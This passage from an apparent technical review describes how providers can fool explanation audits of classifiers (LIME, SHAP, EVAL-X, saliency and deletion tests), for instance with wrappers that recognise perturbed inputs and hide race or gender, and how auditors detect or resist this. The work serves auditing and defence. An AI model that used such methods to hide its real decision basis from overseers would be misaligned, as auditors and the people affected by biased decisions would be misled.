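Hsia and colleagues got past EVAL-X by highlighting the words in each review that occur much more often in the training data under the classifier's predicted label than under the others. This method uses nothing about the classifier except its prediction. With ten words per review, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier. Hsia and colleagues treated a 10% drop as the sign of encoding, so these explanations passed. With 100 words, the evaluator reached 92.4%.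 Single-word explanations failed, with the evaluator right only 61.5% of the time.

The second method chose words by querying the evaluator or, if that was not possible, four imitations of it that the researchers had trained. With the imitations, the explanations passed both of the test's measures from 50 words upward. Keeping the evaluator secret is therefore weak protection if the provider has the training data and knows the training procedure.

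The first method is much like the informative decoy that can pass ROAR, because neither test checks whether the suspect model uses the highlighted parts.

### Hiding race from LIME and SHAP

Like occlusion, LIME and SHAP depend on a model's outputs for altered inputs. LIME adds random noise to every field of a record and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. SHAP replaces random subsets of fields with typical values.

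The attack mentioned earlier, from *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020), started with classifiers that decided by race alone or, for German loan applicants, by gender alone. A random forest detected altered records and sent them to another classifier that used a harmless field. For two of the three datasets, that field was a column of random values added for the attack.

In the table, "fooled" is the percentage of held-out records for which the attack moved the top score from race or gender to the harmless field. "Same decision" is the percentage on which the attacked system still agreed with the biased classifier.

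| Data | LIME fooled | Same decision | SHAP fooled | Same decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 100 | 100 | 84 | 91 |
| Communities and Crime | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| German credit | 91 | 100 | 85 | 80 |

Hiding race from LIME changed none of the provider's decisions, but hiding it from SHAP changed between 9 and 25% of them. This is probably because SHAP's altered records are harder to recognise. LIME's noise gives a yes-or-no field a fractional value, which no real record has, while SHAP leaves many fields untouched. When Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) repeated the attack in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, the random forest correctly separated real records from altered ones about 99% of the time for LIME but only 71 to 85% for SHAP. Each real record that it mistakes for an altered one gets a harmless decision where the provider wanted a biased one.

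Slack and colleagues also varied the quality of the random forest on the reoffending data. When the forest could not tell real records from perturbed ones, LIME and SHAP both ranked race first, so the attack failed. The attack worked very well against LIME once the forest's F1 score passed about 0.8. Against SHAP, it began to work at about 0.45 but improved slowly, and only a very accurate forest hid race completely.

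Switching only the race field in a real record would probably have exposed all of these systems. The switched record still looks real, and if the random forest accepts it, it goes to the biased classifier and the decision reverses. Slack and colleagues did not try this, but it follows from how they built the attack.

Their system, like Hsia's, is a wrapper around two classifiers. Hegde and colleagues instead manipulated the model itself, and they warn that LIME can mislead even when an auditor can verify that the answers come from the model in question. They exploit the fact that a model's probabilities can change a good deal without changing its final decision.

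### Looking for inconsistent answers

The attack requires two sets of rules, and Carmichael and Scheirer used this to detect it. A model that follows one set on real records and another on altered ones will often decide differently on an altered record than on similar real ones.

The auditor first collects real records and the model's decisions on them. For each altered record, the auditor finds the 15 nearest real ones. Let d_same be the distance to those that got the same decision and d_other the distance to those that got a different one. (If there are several, Carmichael and Scheirer use the farthest.) The record's score is

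s = d_other / (d_other + d_same)

If the distances are 1 to neighbours with the same decision and 3 to those with the opposite decision, the score is 0.75. If all 15 neighbours got the opposite decision, the score is 0. The auditor also scores a fresh set of real records, because even an unmanipulated model gives some neighbours different decisions. The test result, Δ, measures how much lower the altered records score than the real ones, using the area between the two cumulative score distributions.

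The table gives Δ for the openly biased classifier and for the attacked system. Where two numbers appear, they are for harmless classifiers that used one and two random columns.

| Data | LIME, no attack | LIME, attack | SHAP, no attack | SHAP, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| German credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |

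For SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 separates the attacked systems from the others. For LIME, only thresholds between 0.11 and 0.12 do. That range is too narrow to rely on, because results varied by about 0.01 between runs and Carmichael and Scheirer identified the working thresholds after seeing the results. LIME's range is narrower because its altered records are so far from real data that even an unattacked classifier's answers look odd.

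A separate threshold for each dataset would be much safer on the reoffending data, where the gap is 0.11 to 0.30. But to set it, the auditor would need a model they already know to be consistent.

Carmichael and Scheirer also repaired the explanations. They replaced altered records that had suspicious answers with newly generated ones, then ran LIME or SHAP on the resulting set. This usually made race or gender the top-ranked feature again. The one clear exception was LIME on Communities and Crime with one random column, where the sensitive feature ranked second more often but not first.

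The method suits an auditor with little access because it needs only final decisions, not probabilities, and it worked almost as well with 10% of the reoffending data. Carmichael and Scheirer recommend spacing out the queries so that the provider does not notice the audit. They did not test a provider who uses the attack only occasionally.

This method would be harder to use on photographs. In a varied collection, an image's nearest neighbours show different things, so disagreement with their labels is weak evidence of manipulation. Measuring distance between the network's internal representations instead would make the distances depend on the network under suspicion. Masking can also change an unmanipulated network's prediction by hiding the object.

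### Making the altered inputs realistic

If an attack depends on recognising altered records, the auditor can try to make those records look real. Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020), in *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, replaced LIME's random noise with a generative adversarial network, which trains a generator to produce records that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. They then used the second network to filter out the least convincing records.

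The experiment is unusually useful because it also includes an attacker who knows the defence. The first attacker trained its detector on ordinary LIME samples. The second had access to the auditor's generator and trained its detector on the generator's output. The table gives the percentage of explanations that ranked the sensitive feature first, or among the first ten.

| Data and rank | Ordinary LIME | Realistic records, attacker unaware | Realistic records, attacker has the generator |
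|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, first of 9 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 84.3 |
| German credit, first of 9 | 0.0 | 60.8 | 28.8 |
| Communities and Crime, first of 100 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Communities and Crime, top ten of 100 | 9.2 | 84.0 | 83.2 |

On the reoffending data, the defence works well even against the informed attacker. On German credit, that attacker keeps gender out of first place in most explanations. On Communities and Crime, the sensitive feature almost never comes first, so an auditor who looked only at the highest-ranked feature would miss it. The defence does usually rank it in the top ten, whereas ordinary LIME does so no more often than chance.

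The figures in the last row depend heavily on the filter. Without it, they were 31.3% against the unaware attacker and 10.8% against the informed one. Saito and colleagues gave the informed attacker the generator but do not mention giving it the filter, so the last column may be too optimistic.

Carmichael and Scheirer cite two other methods, Neighborhood SHAP and EMaP, that also keep altered records closer to real data and weaken the attack. A third, CLIME, relies on expert-written rules about which records are possible, and it works only on discrete data.

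The equivalent for images is to fill the removed regions with generated content instead of black squares. Nobody seems to have repeated Saito's comparison on images with an attacker who has the generator. Generated patches may leave traces that a network can learn to recognise, even if a person can't.

### Combining tests and keeping them secret

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiplied each feature's LIME and SHAP scores, because the two methods have different weaknesses. They first repeated Slack's experiment on the reoffending data and got nearly the same results. The combined score then identified race more than 80% of the time until the attacker's detector reached an F1 of about 0.75. Beyond that, the identification rate declined gradually, while LIME alone failed abruptly.

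This is a modest gain, and multiplication looks like a poor way to combine the methods, because the product is close to zero whenever either score is. In an example from Slack and colleagues, the attack changed race's LIME score from −0.42 to 0, so the product would be 0 whatever race's SHAP score was. The false feature's combined score may also be low, because SHAP should give it little credit if the attack targets only LIME, and this might explain the slower decline. Taking the higher of the two ranks for each feature would at least preserve a high rank from either method. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not build an attack against the combined score, so their experiment shows only how it performs against attacks designed for the individual methods.

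Slack's results suggest that an auditor gains by choosing a method the provider did not expect. Systems built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Changing the settings within one method barely helped. The attack on LIME worked equally well across a wide range of neighbourhood sizes and with a different measure of distance. For SHAP, computing the typical values from 5 or 15 groups of records rather than 10 made no difference, and using zeros instead made the attack stronger.

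By analogy, a fooling model will probably still pass if the auditor changes a black infill to dark grey, but it might fail if the auditor replaces black squares with generated content. After the provider has handed over a fixed copy of the model, the auditor could choose at random among several very different infills and also vary the patch size. Poolpol and colleagues note that the results also depend on whether the tester tracks the score of the predicted class or of the correct one, which gives the auditor another choice.

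Secrecy has limits because the number of common infills is small enough for a provider to train on all of them. Saito's table gives a rough estimate of how much secrecy helps. When the provider knew the generator, the rate at which the sensitive feature was detected in first place fell by 16 percentage points on one dataset, 32 on another and less than one on the third. The auditor also has to run the same random choices on ordinary models to establish what a normal result is.

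### Training on masked inputs

Another remedy, which Hsia and colleagues attribute to Hase and colleagues, is to add randomly masked copies of every training example to the training data so that the model learns to handle masked inputs. This should reduce false alarms on networks that have not been manipulated.

Training on masked examples does less against a dishonest provider, who controls the training and can add a false response at the same time. A network trained on inputs masked with black squares can still recognise the squares. But if a regulator required this training, the auditor could check accuracy on masked inputs. The wrapper from the film-review experiment would score very badly, because it is built to switch away from the predicted label whenever the top-ranked words are missing. To pass, the provider would have to find a false response that keeps most masked predictions correct.

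The auditor could instead train a copy of the suspect model, as Zheng and colleagues do in F-Fidelity. This might erase a false response to masked inputs.

### What a provider has to control

Deletion curves, insertion curves and occlusion checks all measure how the suspect model responds to masked inputs, so a provider has to control those responses. In the earlier example, region A contributes 0.5 to the score, B 0.2, C 0.08 and D 0.02. If a false map swaps A and D, the provider needs a model that responds to every masked image as though A and D had swapped their contributions too. Removing regions in the false map's order then gives an AOPC of 0.556, the same as a correct map gets on the original network, while random order still averages 0.400. Hiding D alone lowers the score by 0.5, so the false map also passes the occlusion check. The loan classifier with the tax term works in a similar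 way.

A cruder model, whose score collapses at any sign of masking, would fail because random order would do as well as the map.

The provider's difficulty is recognising masked images without making mistakes on real ones. A black square is easy to recognise, but if the auditor replaces A with realistic content, the result resembles a real photograph that never contained A. The model must give such photographs their usual score to keep its predictions unchanged. More realistic infill therefore leaves the provider less freedom to score masked images differently.

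ROAR does not depend on these responses, because the auditor trains a new model. Only the choice of marked pixels matters, so an informative decoy can pass, though not every kind of information will do. The words that Hsia and colleagues picked to pass EVAL-X might fail ROAR, because if a word is removed only from reviews of one class, its presence becomes a clue to the other class.

To pass a comparison with reference maps, the provider has to keep the false map about as close to them as honest models' maps are to each other. That should be easier if the false map highlights a feature that honest models use. The provider can also train ordinary models and use their maps as a target. If the auditor also compares responses to masked inputs, the manipulated model's responses have to resemble those of honest models.

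A false saliency map can't match the map the model produced before fine-tuning, so the provider has to withhold the earlier model or supply a fake one.

Copies trained on the suspect model's decisions are also hard to fool if the auditor uses only real inputs, because the model's false responses to masked inputs then never enter the training data. Adding masked inputs to get more data would teach the copies those false responses.

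### Passing several tests at once

Passing one test is often compatible with passing others, so five tests may not be much harder for a provider to pass than one. The swapped response passes deletion, insertion and occlusion. Hsia's wrapper raised both comprehensiveness and sufficiency on a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where the two scores for LIME summed to 1.00, the highest possible total.

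Such models can also pass retraining and reference tests. In the earlier two-field example, the suspect model uses only field B, but ROAR and the maps of honest models both support a false map that ranks field A first. If the suspect model also responds to masked records as though it used A, perturbation tests don't expose the false map either.

The deception is still visible on real records. With accuracies of 90% for A and 85% for B, and independent errors, the two fields indicate different labels in 22% of records, and the suspect model's prediction matches B in all of them. An auditor can count these matches without a map, a mask or a reference model. For photographs, the auditor would need real pictures in which the suspected features indicate different labels, such as a familiar object against an unusual background, and it may be hard to find enough of them.

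Adding tests makes manipulation harder for a provider when the model has to recognize each test in a different way, as the failure of LIME attacks against SHAP suggests. But an auditor can't require a good result on every test, because unmanipulated maps don't achieve that either. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion rank the same saliency methods differently.

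No one knows how much accuracy a provider would lose by training a model against several tests at once. No published experiment appears to have fine-tuned one network against both saliency maps and perturbation tests. Baniecki and Biecek list fine-tuned models and adversarial wrappers as separate kinds of attack. In *Explainable but Vulnerable*, Mia and Pritom (2025) studied several tactics for attacking explanations in cybersecurity, including fairwashing and backdoors.

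Two experiments come close to training a model to pass these tests. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) targeted counterfactual explanations, which give a person the smallest change that would reverse a decision. The training loss combined accuracy with the result of the search for that change. On the Communities and Crime data, one trained network seemed to require about equal changes from the protected group and everyone else, at 35.7 and 35.3 on the paper's scale of effort. After a small, fixed adjustment to the records outside the protected group, the figure for those records fell to 1.8. The network's accuracy stayed within 1% of ordinary networks' accuracy. A provider can therefore train a model to manipulate the result of a procedure with many steps, as well as a gradient.

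The other is the work on tabular data by Dimanov and colleagues. Their gradient penalty also lowered a sensitive feature's rank under LIME, although they did not train the model against LIME. When the penalty was far too large, the model ignored every feature and gave a constant answer. Deeper networks kept more of their advantage over models trained with the feature held constant, which suggests that large models may have more room for this kind of manipulation. But Dimanov and colleagues ran no deletion curves and did not switch the feature record by record, so their results don't show whether the network would have passed either test.
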